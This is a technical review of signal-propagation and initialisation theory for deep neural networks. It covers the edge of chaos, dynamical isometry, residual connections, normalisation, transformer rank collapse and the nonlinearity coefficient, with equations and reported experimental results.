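These networks are narrow for their depth, so infinite-width theory describes them less well than wider ones. Even so, the results contradict the strong claim in Schoenholz and colleagues' abstract that networks may be trained "precisely when information can travel through them". Networks that fail to train despite meeting this condition do not contradict the weaker hypothesis in the body of the paper, that propagation is necessary for training.

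ξ_c is infinite along the whole edge, so it cannot explain the gap between the two tanh networks there. Caesar attributes most of the improvement to the choice of position on the edge and to smaller weights in the first layer. Signals fade at the zero-bias end, while further along the line moderately different inputs become alike sooner. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* reports that most points on the line train poorly unless the bias variance is very small. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* instead proposes that learning is best where the edge comes close to a second line, on which the outputs of tanh are spread most evenly between −1 and 1. In Caesar's calculations, the best position also depends on depth, with a signal size q* of about 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

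## The view that average stability is not enough

Some of Caesar's 96-layer networks started exactly on the edge of chaos and still failed to train. One possible reason is that χ₁ is an average over directions. A layer has a χ₁ of 1 if it leaves every small difference unchanged, but also if it doubles the squared length of half of them and erases the other half. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) argued that a network should start with almost no stretching or shrinking in any direction, a much stronger condition than a χ₁ of 1.

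### What the average hides

A network maps a small sphere of inputs around a point to an ellipsoid. The half-axes of this ellipsoid, divided by the radius of the sphere, are the singular values of the Jacobian. On the edge of chaos, the mean of their squares is 1. Dynamical isometry requires all of them to be close to 1, so the sphere remains nearly a sphere. Backpropagation then preserves the lengths of error vectors and the angles between them.

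A random difference sent through the network mixes all the axes, so its squared length changes by roughly the average factor and does not reveal whether the network is isometric. Training is more sensitive to uneven stretching, because the most stretched direction limits the step size, and a step that is safe there may hardly change the network along the directions that shrink.

Linear networks, in which φ(x) = x, show how the singular values spread. Without biases, the edge is at a weight variance of 1 and the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, and so does a product of orthogonal matrices. If every layer's weight matrix is orthogonal at initialization, all the Jacobian's singular values are 1 at any depth.

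The squared singular values of a single wide Gaussian matrix, by contrast, range from 0 to 4, with an arithmetic mean of 1 but a geometric mean of only 1/e. The volume of the ellipsoid depends on the product of the singular values, and volume factors multiply from layer to layer, so the geometric mean falls by a factor of e with every layer while the arithmetic mean stays at 1. According to Pennington and colleagues' formula for the spectrum, a 100-layer network stretches only about 3% of directions, the most extreme one by a factor of 273 in squared length. Half of all directions shrink by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

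Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already shown that this affects learning in linear networks. With orthogonal weights, deeper networks do not need more passes through the data to train, but with Gaussian weights they do.

### Why tanh can approach isometry and ReLU cannot

In a nonlinear network, each layer also multiplies each neuron's signal by the slope φ′. At infinite width, the variance of the squared singular values at the edge of chaos is then the sum of two contributions from each layer. The first is 1 if the layer's weights are Gaussian and 0 if they are orthogonal. The second is the variance of φ′² divided by the square of the mean of φ′². If the slope is always 0 or 1, this equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of neurons with slope 1.

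For ReLU, p is 1/2 at every signal size, so the second contribution is always 1. The singular values of orthogonal ReLU networks are therefore as spread out as those of Gaussian linear networks, whatever the weight variance. Pennington and colleagues compared ReLU with hard tanh, which has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Moving along the critical line towards its zero-bias end makes the signals smaller, so fewer neurons reach the flat parts and p approaches 1. The table gives the results of their formulas for 100 layers, with a mean squared singular value of 1 in every row.

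| Activation and weights | Variance of squared singular values | Largest squared singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian | 100 | 273 |
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 200 | 544 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | 100 | 270 |
| Hard tanh with 1% of neurons on the flat parts, Gaussian | 101 | 276 |
| Hard tanh with 1% of neurons on the flat parts, orthogonal | 1 | 2.7 |

Isometry therefore needs both orthogonal weights and an activation function that is nearly linear for small signals. To keep the variance near 1 at depth L, only about one neuron in L can be on the flat parts of the activation function. For a 200-layer hard-tanh network, this means a signal size of about 0.13.

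Pennington and colleagues then trained 200-layer networks with 400 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10. They used three starting points with χ₁ = 1: tanh with a weight variance of 1.05, tanh with a weight variance of 2, and ReLU. At each point they tried Gaussian and orthogonal weights with four optimisers, and tuned the learning rate for each combination. The orthogonal tanh networks with the smaller weight variance learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Orthogonal weights helped a lot at that starting point but little at the other two, as the theory predicts.

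The comparison with ReLU probably overstates the effect of isometry. After 200 layers on the edge, a wide ReLU network reduces the dissimilarity of two unrelated inputs to about 0.001, while the tanh network with the smaller weight variance preserves more than 80% of it. The ReLU networks may have trained slowly for that reason. Comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights in tanh networks at the same point on the edge gives better evidence, because signal size and correlation follow the same recursions for both when the networks are wide.

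In further runs with orthogonal tanh networks, the number of SGD steps needed to reach 25% accuracy grew only as the square root of the depth, provided the learning rate was tuned. Networks learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy when they started with a small positive signal size, rather than the signal size of zero that perfect isometry requires. The small positive size also kept the singular values closer together later in training.

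### Ten thousand layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each layer has multiple channels, and each channel has a value at every position in the image. A filter computes a new value from the values of all the channels in a small neighbourhood. When there are many channels, the edge of chaos lies at the same weight and bias variances as in a fully connected network.

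They compared orthogonal and Gaussian filters in tanh networks of 4,000 layers, with the same critical weight variance and no skip connections or normalisation. On MNIST, the Gaussian network was still below 60% accuracy after about 60 epochs. The orthogonal one passed 60% after one epoch and reached 95% after about seven.

On CIFAR-10, however, test accuracy fell as networks with plain orthogonal filters became deeper, even though networks of many depths fitted the training images perfectly. Test accuracy was about 70% at 2,048 layers, and at 8,192 layers it was only slightly higher than that of a fully connected network.

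Xiao and colleagues attribute this to blurring. Ordinary random filters spread their weights evenly over the neighbourhood, so each layer averages similarities over adjacent positions. With a filter three positions wide on a ring of eight positions, each layer multiplies the slowest-fading spatial pattern by about 0.80, even on the edge of chaos, which leaves 0.002% of it after 50 layers. Only the part of the signal that is uniform across the image gets through a very deep network.

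Their remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, sets every filter weight to zero except those at the central position, which form an orthogonal matrix across the channels. At the start of training, each position in effect has its own fully connected network, so no blurring occurs. Training can later make the other weights nonzero. With this initialisation, networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers all trained in about the same number of epochs. The 10,000-layer networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

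To check this explanation, Xiao and colleagues trained networks with Gaussian weights in five patterns, ranging from all the variance at the centre to an even spread. Test accuracy fell faster with depth when the pattern blurred more. Since none of these weights were orthogonal, the loss of accuracy came from the blurring and not from a lack of isometry.

Test accuracy stopped improving with depth somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. The networks shrank the images early on to save computation, which limited their accuracy. A 50-layer network without this step reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues conclude that skip connections and normalisation probably do more than make deep networks trainable.

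### Which point on the edge to choose

Orthogonal weights do not stop the slow drift of similarities on the edge, where each layer turns a small dissimilarity ε into about ε − κε². The coefficient κ depends on the activation function and the position on the critical line. It comes from the second derivative of the correlation recursion, f, at c = 1:

f″(1) = σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* z)²] = 2κ.

Each layer therefore adds about κ to 1/ε. After many layers the starting value hardly matters, so the dissimilarity approaches 1/(κℓ) at layer ℓ.

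For ReLU, each layer instead removes about 0.30 ε^(3/2), producing the faster 1/ℓ² decay. Hayou and colleagues tested networks on the edge with 200 layers of 300 neurons. Tanh networks reached 97.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 93.6% for ReLU, and 44.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.6%. A smooth activation function does not guarantee high accuracy, however, since a shifted version of softplus, which is also smooth, stayed at about 10% on its edge, where its signal size goes to zero.

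In a tanh network, moving towards the zero-bias end of the line can make κ arbitrarily small. The quantity 1/κ, roughly the number of layers over which a large dissimilarity halves, is about 6 at a signal size of 0.57, 14 at 0.31 and 45 at 0.14. If the signals are too small, though, the network is nearly linear, so Hayou and colleagues recommend choosing a bias variance that makes 1/κ about equal to the depth. This rule gives a bias standard deviation of 0.071 for 30 layers and 0.022 for 200. A numerical search for the best test accuracy found 0.08 and 0.02. At Caesar's preferred points for 32 and 96 layers, 1/κ is slightly less than half the depth, so the best point moves in the same direction with depth under both approaches, but its exact position differs.

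*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* instead favours points near the line on which the outputs of tanh spread most evenly between −1 and 1. For bell-curve sums with mean square q, the relative entropy between a uniform distribution and the distribution of the outputs is

½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2,

which is smallest at q = π²/12, or about 0.82. The weight and bias variances that produce this signal size form the line of uniformity, σ_b² = 0.822 − 0.359σ_w². It crosses the edge of chaos at a weight variance of 2.00 and a bias variance of 0.104.

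The experiments support this line as a rough upper limit, but not as the best place to start. In 100-layer networks trained on MNIST at a typical learning rate, accuracy dropped once the weight variance exceeded about 2.5. At lower learning rates, it dropped only at much higher variances. Below the crossing, all points on the edge did equally well except those at the nearly linear end. Pennington and colleagues' tanh networks that started almost exactly at the crossing learned far more slowly than their orthogonal ones, which started at a weight variance of 1.05.

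### When the signal size drifts

Small signals help keep a network close to isometry, but in a tanh network without biases they keep shrinking. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) counter this by randomly assigning each neuron either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)). For a small signal size q, the mean squared output of tanh neurons is 2q² below a linear function of q, and that of Swish neurons is 3q²/16 above a linear function of q. These deviations cancel when 32 of every 35 neurons, or 91%, use Swish.

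In simulations with larger inputs, the signal size stayed constant through the layers when about 83% of neurons used Swish. Lesser and Chowdhury also trained networks on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, and networks with close to this proportion of Swish gave better test results than networks using either function alone. However, these networks had only two hidden layers. Lesser and Chowdhury's reasoning implies that shallow networks should gain little from the critical mixture, so the improvement may have another cause.

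For some other activation functions, the signal size can explode even though χ₁ is 1. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) studied functions that set most neurons' outputs to zero to save computation, such as a ReLU that stays at zero until its input exceeds a positive threshold. On the edge of chaos, the recursion for the signal size has a slope of exactly 1 at q* and curves upwards. In a network of limited width, random variation soon pushes the signal size above q*, and it then grows without bound. This is why deep networks failed to train when a large share of their neurons output zero.

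Capping the outputs brings the slope below 1 and makes q* stable. With the cap, fully connected networks that had 85% of their neurons silent were about as accurate as ordinary ReLU networks. Price and colleagues note that the capped functions still cannot reach dynamical isometry, so training does not require it.

### Shaping the similarity curve

Another approach designs a single curve for the whole network, which gives the correlation between two outputs as a function of the correlation between their inputs. In a very deep ReLU network on the edge, nearly every pair of inputs produces almost identical outputs, so this curve is almost flat. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called Deep Kernel Shaping, which keeps the curve closer to the diagonal, where the two correlations are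 equal.

With the signal size fixed at 1, the curve is a power series in c whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Martens and colleagues set its value at c = 0 to zero, which removes the constant term. They also set its slope at c = 1 to a number moderately above 1, usually 1.5, so the coefficients of the terms beyond the linear one add up to at most 0.5. A slope of exactly 1 would make the network linear. To meet these conditions, they shift and rescale the input and output of each activation function before training. In a plain network of 100 layers, the slope of 1.5 corresponds to a χ₁ of about 1.004 per layer, so the network starts slightly on the chaotic side.

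Martens and colleagues tested Deep Kernel Shaping on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tuned the learning rate automatically for each competing method. With K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, plain networks of about 100 layers trained as fast as standard ResNets, which have skip connections and normalisation. With SGD, the plain networks trained more slowly than the ResNets. An edge-of-chaos initialisation with Delta-Orthogonal weights trained considerably more slowly than Deep Kernel Shaping under both optimisers. But the networks that used Deep Kernel Shaping overfitted more than ResNets, and with K-FAC the method worked less well for ReLU than for other activation functions.

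Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, addressed both problems with a tailored rectifier. This is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. After rescaling to keep the signal size constant, each layer turns the correlation c into

c + (1 − α)²/(π(1 + α²)) × (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c).

The slope of this expression at c = 1 is 1 for every α, so the network always starts on the edge of chaos. But the closer α is to 1, the more slowly similarities drift. Zhang and colleagues choose α for each depth so that the network's outputs for two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For a plain 100-layer network and a target of 0.9, the formula gives an α of about 0.57. In an ordinary ReLU network of that depth, the correlation would be about 0.996.

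The table shows their ImageNet validation accuracies after 90 epochs. The first two columns of results are for plain networks with Delta-Orthogonal weights.

| Layers and optimiser | ReLU on the edge | Tailored rectifier on the edge | Standard ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, K-FAC | 72.6% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 50, SGD | 63.7% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| 101, K-FAC | 71.8% | 74.2% | 77.8% |
| 101, SGD | 41.6% | 70.0% | 77.9% |

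With SGD, going from 50 to 101 layers lowered the accuracy of the ReLU networks by 22 percentage points and that of the tailored ones by only 1. After 180 epochs with K-FAC, the tailored networks were within 0.6 points of the ResNet at 50 layers and 1.7 points at 101. Adjusting the shape of tanh also raised accuracy at 50 layers with SGD, from 55.7% for an ordinary tanh network at the edge of chaos to 69.5%.

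These results support the claim that χ₁ = 1 is not enough, but weaken the case for isometry as the missing condition. Zhang and colleagues also tried the tanh initialisation designed for dynamical isometry, and it did worse than their other tanh networks on the edge. The tailored rectifier is far from isometric too. With orthogonal weights, the squared singular values of the 100-layer example have a variance of about 26, compared with 100 for ReLU and about 1 for the nearly isometric hard-tanh network. On ImageNet, preserving the similarities between inputs seems to have mattered more than equalising the singular values.

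## The view that architecture removes the need for tuning

The standard ResNets that beat plain networks on ImageNet needed no orthogonal weights or tailored activation functions. Unlike the plain networks, they had skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Nearly all large models now contain both, and one view is that this makes a finely tuned initialisation unnecessary. Defenders of the edge of chaos agree that such networks tolerate a wide range of weight variances, but argue that this is because the two components hold the network near criticality. That would also explain why kernel shaping can partly replace them.

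### What a skip connection does to the stretch factor

A layer with a skip connection computes

x^(l+1) = x^l + a F(x^l),

where the branch F contains the random weights and a sets its strength. If two inputs differ by a small δ before the layer, they differ by δ + aJδ after it, where J is the Jacobian of the branch. The squared length of the new difference is

|δ|² + 2a δ·Jδ + a²|Jδ|².

The random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the middle term averages to zero. If the branch alone multiplies squared differences by χ, the whole layer multiplies them by

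1 + a²χ.

Squared gradients grow by the same factor during backpropagation. The factor is never below 1, so on average gradients cannot vanish, but they can easily explode. With a = 1, a branch exactly on the edge of chaos (χ = 1) doubles squared differences at every layer, which multiplies them by about 10³⁰ over 100 layers.

Scaling down the branches solves this. If a² = 1/L, squared gradients grow by a factor of (1 + χ/L)^L over L layers, which stays below e^χ at any depth. In a plain network of 100 layers, a χ of 0.5 shrinks squared gradients by a factor of about 10³⁰, and a χ of 2 magnifies them by about as much. With scaled branches, the same values of χ magnify them by factors of only 1.6 and 7.2. A fourfold error in the weight variance therefore has little effect with scaled branches, though it would make the plain network untrainable.

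The same arithmetic supports the reply. With a² = 1/1,000 and χ = 1, each layer of a thousand-layer network has a factor of 1.001, about as close to 1 as a plain network of that depth requires. The network still has to meet the condition, but the designer now ensures this by choosing a instead of setting the weight variance precisely.

Kaiming He and three co-workers introduced residual networks (ResNets) in 2015, a year before researchers applied mean-field theory to the phases of deep networks. The main idea behind ResNets was an identity path that lets a signal pass through many layers unchanged.

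### From exponential to polynomial decay

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed fully connected residual networks with branches at full strength. With tanh, growth is slower than exponential. Each tanh branch can add only a limited amount to the signal size q, so q is roughly proportional to l after l layers. As the sums grow, more of them fall on the flat ends of tanh, and the share on the steep part decreases as 1/√q. The stretch factor at layer l is therefore about 1 + k/√l for a constant k, and the product over L layers is about e^(2k√L). Making the network four times as deep squares the total growth, whereas exponential growth would raise it to the fourth power.

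Information about similarity lasts longer still. By layer l, a new branch contributes only about 1/l of the accumulated signal, so it closes only a fraction δ/l of the gap between the correlation and its final value, where δ is now a constant. The gap therefore shrinks as a power law, l^(−δ), whereas in a plain tanh network away from the edge it shrinks exponentially. Yang and Schoenholz found that δ lies between 0.36 and 0.5, depending on the variances, so 32% to 43% of the gap at layer 10 remains at layer 100. They write that such networks "hover over the edge of chaos".

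ReLU has no upper bound to limit the branches' outputs, so signals and backward errors both grow exponentially. In one set of simulations, the signals overflowed the computer's number format after about 100 layers. The weight gradients still have about the same size in every layer, because each is the product of a backward error, which grows towards the input, and a forward signal, which grows at the same rate towards the output.

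When Yang and Schoenholz trained such networks on MNIST, the best settings depended on depth. For one type of tanh network with L layers, the largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy was about 170/L, or 1.7 at 100 layers and 0.85 at 200. A limit on total gradient growth would produce this pattern. The most accurate ReLU networks, by contrast, had the largest gradient growth that avoided overflow, and the best predictor of their accuracy was how far apart the network pushed two inputs.

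Skip connections alone therefore leave some tuning to do. Yang and Schoenholz conclude that neither Glorot and Bengio's rule nor He initialisation can be optimal for residual networks, because neither takes depth into account. But their ReLU result also fits poorly with the criticality view, since the networks with the steadiest gradients did not perform best.

### Why batch normalisation alone makes gradients explode

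Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average over a batch of training examples, then divides by the neuron's standard deviation over that batch. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to keep the distribution of each layer's inputs steady during training, not to reach a critical point. Multiplying all the weights by ten has no effect on a normalised network, so the theory no longer depends on the weight variance.

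A steady signal size is not enough to remove the need for tuning. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that gradients explode in fully connected networks that use batch normalisation without skip connections.

The ReLU case takes only a few lines. In a large batch, each neuron's normalised sums have mean 0 and variance 1. As in a plain network, ReLU halves squared differences. It also narrows the spread of the signals across the batch. Their mean square is 1/2 and their mean is 1/√(2π), which leaves a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. The next normalisation stretches this back to 1 and stretches squared differences by the same factor, 1/0.34. Together the two steps give

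χ = (1/2) / (1/2 − 1/(2π)) = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47.

For other activation functions, the numerator is the mean squared slope of φ and the denominator is the variance of its output. With bell-curve inputs, this ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if φ is a straight line. For tanh it is about 1.18. Any nonlinear activation function therefore puts the network on the exploding side, whatever the weight variance.

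Over 50 ReLU layers, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 200 million. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train at any batch size, and the limit was nearly the same with RMSProp and on CIFAR-10. Making the activation functions closer to linear allowed deeper networks to train. Ioffe and Szegedy had conjectured that batch normalisation might bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1, but this analysis shows the opposite for untrained networks.

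Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite severe gradient explosion at the start. The first training step gives the early layers very large weights, because their gradients are the largest. Since normalisation cancels the effect of weight size on a layer's output, the main lasting effect of this step is to shrink those layers' later gradients in proportion, which evens out the gradients across layers. In deeper networks, the early layers' gradients shrink so much that those layers almost stop learning. At moderate depth, normalisation can make a network trainable even if it starts far from criticality, which is evidence for the architectural view.

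### Layer normalisation inside a skip connection

Layer normalisation rescales each input's signals separately, using their average and spread over the neurons of a layer. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) showed that a network is critical at any weight and bias variance if each branch begins with layer normalisation and the skip connections have full strength.

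Each branch now receives a signal of standard size, so it adds a constant amount to q on the skip path, and q again grows in proportion to l. The normalisation divides the signal by √q, which divides squared differences by q. The stretch factor at layer l is therefore about 1 + c/l, and the product over L layers grows as L^c, a power law of the kind typical of a critical point.

Without biases, c is the mean squared slope of φ divided by its mean squared output. This ratio is 1 for ReLU. The weight variance cancels because it multiplies both the stretch of each branch and the signal size that the next normalisation divides by. The same reasoning applies to batch normalisation and explains why it works in ResNets even though it fails on its own.

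The table compares the growth laws for 100 layers, setting the constant in each law to 1.

| Design | Stretch factor at layer l | Total growth of squared gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections with ReLU | 1 + c | 10³⁰ |
| Skip connections with tanh | 1 + c/√l | 15 million |
| Skip connections with layer normalisation in the branches | 1 + c/l | 101 |
| Skip connections with branches scaled by 1/√L | 1 + c/L | 2.7 |

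Doshi and colleagues also calculated how gradients behave when the skip path multiplies its signal by a number μ below 1. For a tanh network without biases, their formula gives a gradient depth scale of about 6 layers with no skip path and 57 layers at μ² = 0.9. The depth scale becomes infinite at μ = 1.

They then trained 100-block MLP-Mixers, image networks built from fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10. The networks trained well from various initialisations at μ = 1, but only near the critical line at μ = 0.5. Both versions had normalisation and skip connections, so the tolerance to initialisation depended on combining these components in a way that keeps the network critical, not just on having them.

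The position of the normalisation matters too. The original 2017 transformer normalised the skip path after every addition. This resets q, so every new branch makes up a similar share of the signal and the stretch factor need not approach 1 with depth. According to *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026), work from 2020 showed that moving the normalisation into the branch removes the depth-dependent gradient explosion and makes the scale of the initial weights matter less.

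### Transformers and rank collapse

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. In text, a token usually stands for a word or part of a word. Each block has an attention branch, which gives every token a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, and an MLP branch, a small fully connected network that then processes each token separately. A transformer has to keep both different inputs and the tokens within one input distinguishable.

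At initialisation, the attention weights are usually close to uniform, so all tokens receive nearly the same average. Without skip connections, a single layer would make them almost identical. With skip connections, the difference between two tokens survives, but the part they share grows, so the difference shrinks relative to their size. This leads to rank collapse, in which all the token vectors lie along one line. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* shows that rank collapse hinders training. If all tokens are alike, it doesn't matter which ones attention selects, so training provides little information about how to change the selection.

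*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* describes the opposite failure, entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on very few tokens and training becomes unstable. It uses signal-propagation theory to calculate which initialisations avoid both failures.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) treated tokens as particles that move from layer to layer. Attention pulls the particles together, while an MLP with large enough weights pushes them apart. They assumed that all tokens have the same length and all pairs have the same angle, so two numbers describe the whole configuration. They found a transition between an ordered phase, in which the tokens collapse to a line, and a chaotic phase, in which the tokens spread out until all pairs are equally far apart.

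The angle exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which one block multiplies the dissimilarity of nearly identical tokens. A separate gradient exponent measures how fast gradients grow or shrink. In a plain network both change sign at the edge of chaos, but in a transformer they change sign along different lines, which gives four phases. When the branches are strong, keeping gradients steady requires smaller MLP weights than keeping token angles steady. The two lines meet where the branches are very weak. Cowsik and colleagues think this explains why the existing rule of scaling branches by 1/√L works.

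To test whether the exponents predict performance, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers for 15 epochs on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 categories. They varied the branch strength and the MLP weight variance across networks. The lowest test loss among networks with a given value of either exponent rose as that value moved away from zero. Some networks with one exponent at zero still did badly. A formula that combined the sizes of both exponents closely fitted the final loss, up to the level of random guessing. Cowsik and colleagues concluded that having both exponents at zero is necessary and sufficient for a low loss.

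This is striking for numbers computed before training, but the conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers used the training results to fit the formula's weights, and they tested only one dataset, one depth and one learning rate. Some of the networks learned nothing, which makes a good overall fit easier. In one place the researchers describe the exponents more cautiously, as setting a lower bound on the loss. For the one-directional attention common in language models, they checked that the exponents behave similarly but did not train any networks.

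### Taking the normalisation out again

If normalisation works by keeping a network critical, replacing it with something that doesn't should make tuning necessary again. Two recent designs, Dynamic Tanh (DyT) and Dynamic erf (Derf), allow a test. They replace each layer normalisation in a transformer with the S-shaped functions tanh(αh) and erf(αh), respectively. Their designers started from the observation that layer normalisation in transformers produces input–output curves resembling these functions, rather than from criticality theory.

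Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how gradients grow in transformers with and without layer normalisation. With layer normalisation in the branches, squared gradients grow as a power of depth. The exponent is 2/3 for the default weights of a standard vision transformer, so this growth is about four times as large in a network eight times as deep. Transformers that use DyT or Derf instead behave like Yang and Schoenholz's tanh networks, because the fraction of signals on the steep part of the curve falls only as 1/√q. Their gradients grow as the exponential of the square root of depth, and larger weights can make this growth arbitrarily steep. Alekseev calls this regime subcritical, although its gradients explode rather than vanish.

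The training results fit this analysis. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Derf transformers learned more slowly as they got deeper and failed beyond a certain depth. Transformers with layer normalisation learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. They also remained stable when Alekseev made most of their initial weights up to four times as large, while Derf models with a large α did not. A smaller α made Derf more stable, but at α = 0.1 it learned much more slowly.

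Alekseev ran each setting once and stopped most runs after 10 to 20 epochs, so the experiments show where training becomes unstable but not which design ends up more accurate. The instability matters less at ordinary depths if α is small. Normalisation-free transformers are therefore usable, but they need careful tuning that normalisation had made unnecessary.

Other designers scale the branches or weights according to depth. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* traces Admin, an initialisation method from 2020, to the diagnosis that residual branches were amplifying disturbances. Another method from that year used depth-dependent initial weights to eliminate layer normalisation. In 2022, DeepNorm extended the analysis of stability to very deep transformers. *Transformers Get Stable* took a more theoretical approach, deriving formulas for the size of signals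 and gradients throughout the model. The resulting scheme, DeepScaleLM, keeps both at a standard size and made it possible to train 1,000-layer transformers. These methods start from different diagnoses, but they all try to prevent the effects of many layers from compounding.

### Hyper-connections and a gain of 3,000

In recent work on large language models, training can alter the skip path itself. Hyper-connections replace the single skip path with several parallel streams, typically four, and each layer mixes them with a learned matrix. Over many layers, a signal on the streams is multiplied by the product of these matrices, whereas an ordinary skip connection would leave it unchanged.

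In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) measured this product in a language model with 27 billion parameters. They measured gain as the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the product for the forward direction, or in any column for the backward direction. An ideal skip path has a gain of 1, but with hyper-connections the gain peaked at about 3,000. The training loss jumped at around step 12,000, as the gradients became unstable. Because the mixing matrices change during training, a good initialisation alone could not guarantee that the gain would stay near 1.

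Removing the mixing would have fixed the problem but lost most of the benefit. In a preliminary test, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, of which mixing between streams accounted for 0.022. The DeepSeek team instead restricted each mixing matrix to non-negative entries whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Each output stream is then a weighted average of the input streams, and the average over all streams stays the same. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so its gain is exactly 1 at any depth. With four streams, the method added 6.7% to training time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's V4 models use this method.

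Xie and colleagues were inspired by the identity path of residual networks, but their condition resembles criticality because it stops the product of many layers from growing or shrinking the average signal. Unlike criticality, it applies throughout training, and it covers only the skip path.

In practice, the constraint holds only approximately, because the method repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of each matrix but, as *mHC-lite* (2026) notes, stops after 20 rounds. *mHC-lite* instead builds each matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams, so the row and column sums are exact. But four streams have 24 permutations and eight have 40,320, and *KromHC* (2026) points out that this growth prevents the approach from scaling to many streams.

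Even an exact constraint does not preserve everything the streams carry. Suppose there are two streams, and each layer replaces each one with 90% of itself plus 10% of the other. Their average stays the same, but the difference between them shrinks by 20% per layer, so after 20 layers the skip path retains about 1% of that difference. Training can avoid this by keeping the matrices close to the identity, but the constraint does not require that.

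## The view that the edge is the wrong target

Normalisation, scaled branches and constrained skip paths keep signals and gradients steady over many layers. Some critics argue that steadiness is the wrong goal, because a network that trains smoothly may still make many errors on new data. The fullest case against targeting the edge of chaos is in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp, 2021), a book-length study of how to choose an architecture without training it.

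### Philipp's objections

Part of the case concerns definitions. The theory assigns a network to a phase only if every layer has the same activation function and the same weight and bias variances. Convolutions, dropout and skip connections each needed their own version of the theory. Papers in this tradition often attribute failure to a signal not propagating, but Philipp points out that they never define signal propagation.

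Philipp also doubts that correlations between inputs are the right thing to preserve. Adding the same constant vector to every input makes the inputs more correlated, but batch normalisation after a linear first layer removes the shift. In Philipp's test on five-layer ReLU networks of this kind, with the first layer's weights frozen, shifts of seven different sizes changed the correlation between inputs without changing the test error.

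The more serious objection is that the phases describe infinitely deep networks. A chaotic network of moderate depth may be only slightly chaotic overall, and a critical one may be badly behaved after a single layer. To show this, Philipp needed a measure for whole networks of any depth.

### The nonlinearity coefficient

For a network f with Jacobian J, the nonlinearity coefficient is

NLC = √( E[Tr(J Cov_x Jᵀ)] / Tr(Cov_f) ).

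Here Cov_x and Cov_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and E is the average over the inputs. The numerator is the variance the outputs would have if the network were replaced by a linear function that matches its slope at one input, averaged over the choice of that input. The denominator is the actual variance of the outputs. A linear network has the same slope everywhere, so its coefficient is 1. Philipp proves that with Gaussian inputs every other network has a coefficient above 1.

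For a single ReLU whose input follows the standard normal distribution, the mean squared slope is 1/2 and the output variance is about 0.34, as in the calculation for batch normalisation, so the coefficient is √(0.5/0.34) ≈ 1.21. For sin(kx) with the same input, the coefficient is k√(coth k²). This is close to 1 when k is small and the curve is almost straight over the range of the inputs, and close to k when the curve oscillates rapidly.

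The coefficient also indicates how sensitive a network is to noise. Random noise 1/NLC the size of the inputs changes the output about as much as switching to a different input would. At a coefficient of 1,000, randomly changing every pixel by 0.1%, which is too little to see, is enough to have this effect.

In a wide network that keeps its signal size steady and its average output at zero, the coefficients of the layers multiply. SELU, an activation function that is linear for positive inputs and levels off for negative ones, has a coefficient of 1.035, so fifty layers have a combined coefficient of 1.035⁵⁰, or about 5.6. Such a network is chaotic, with a χ₁ of about 1.07, but its overall nonlinearity is modest.

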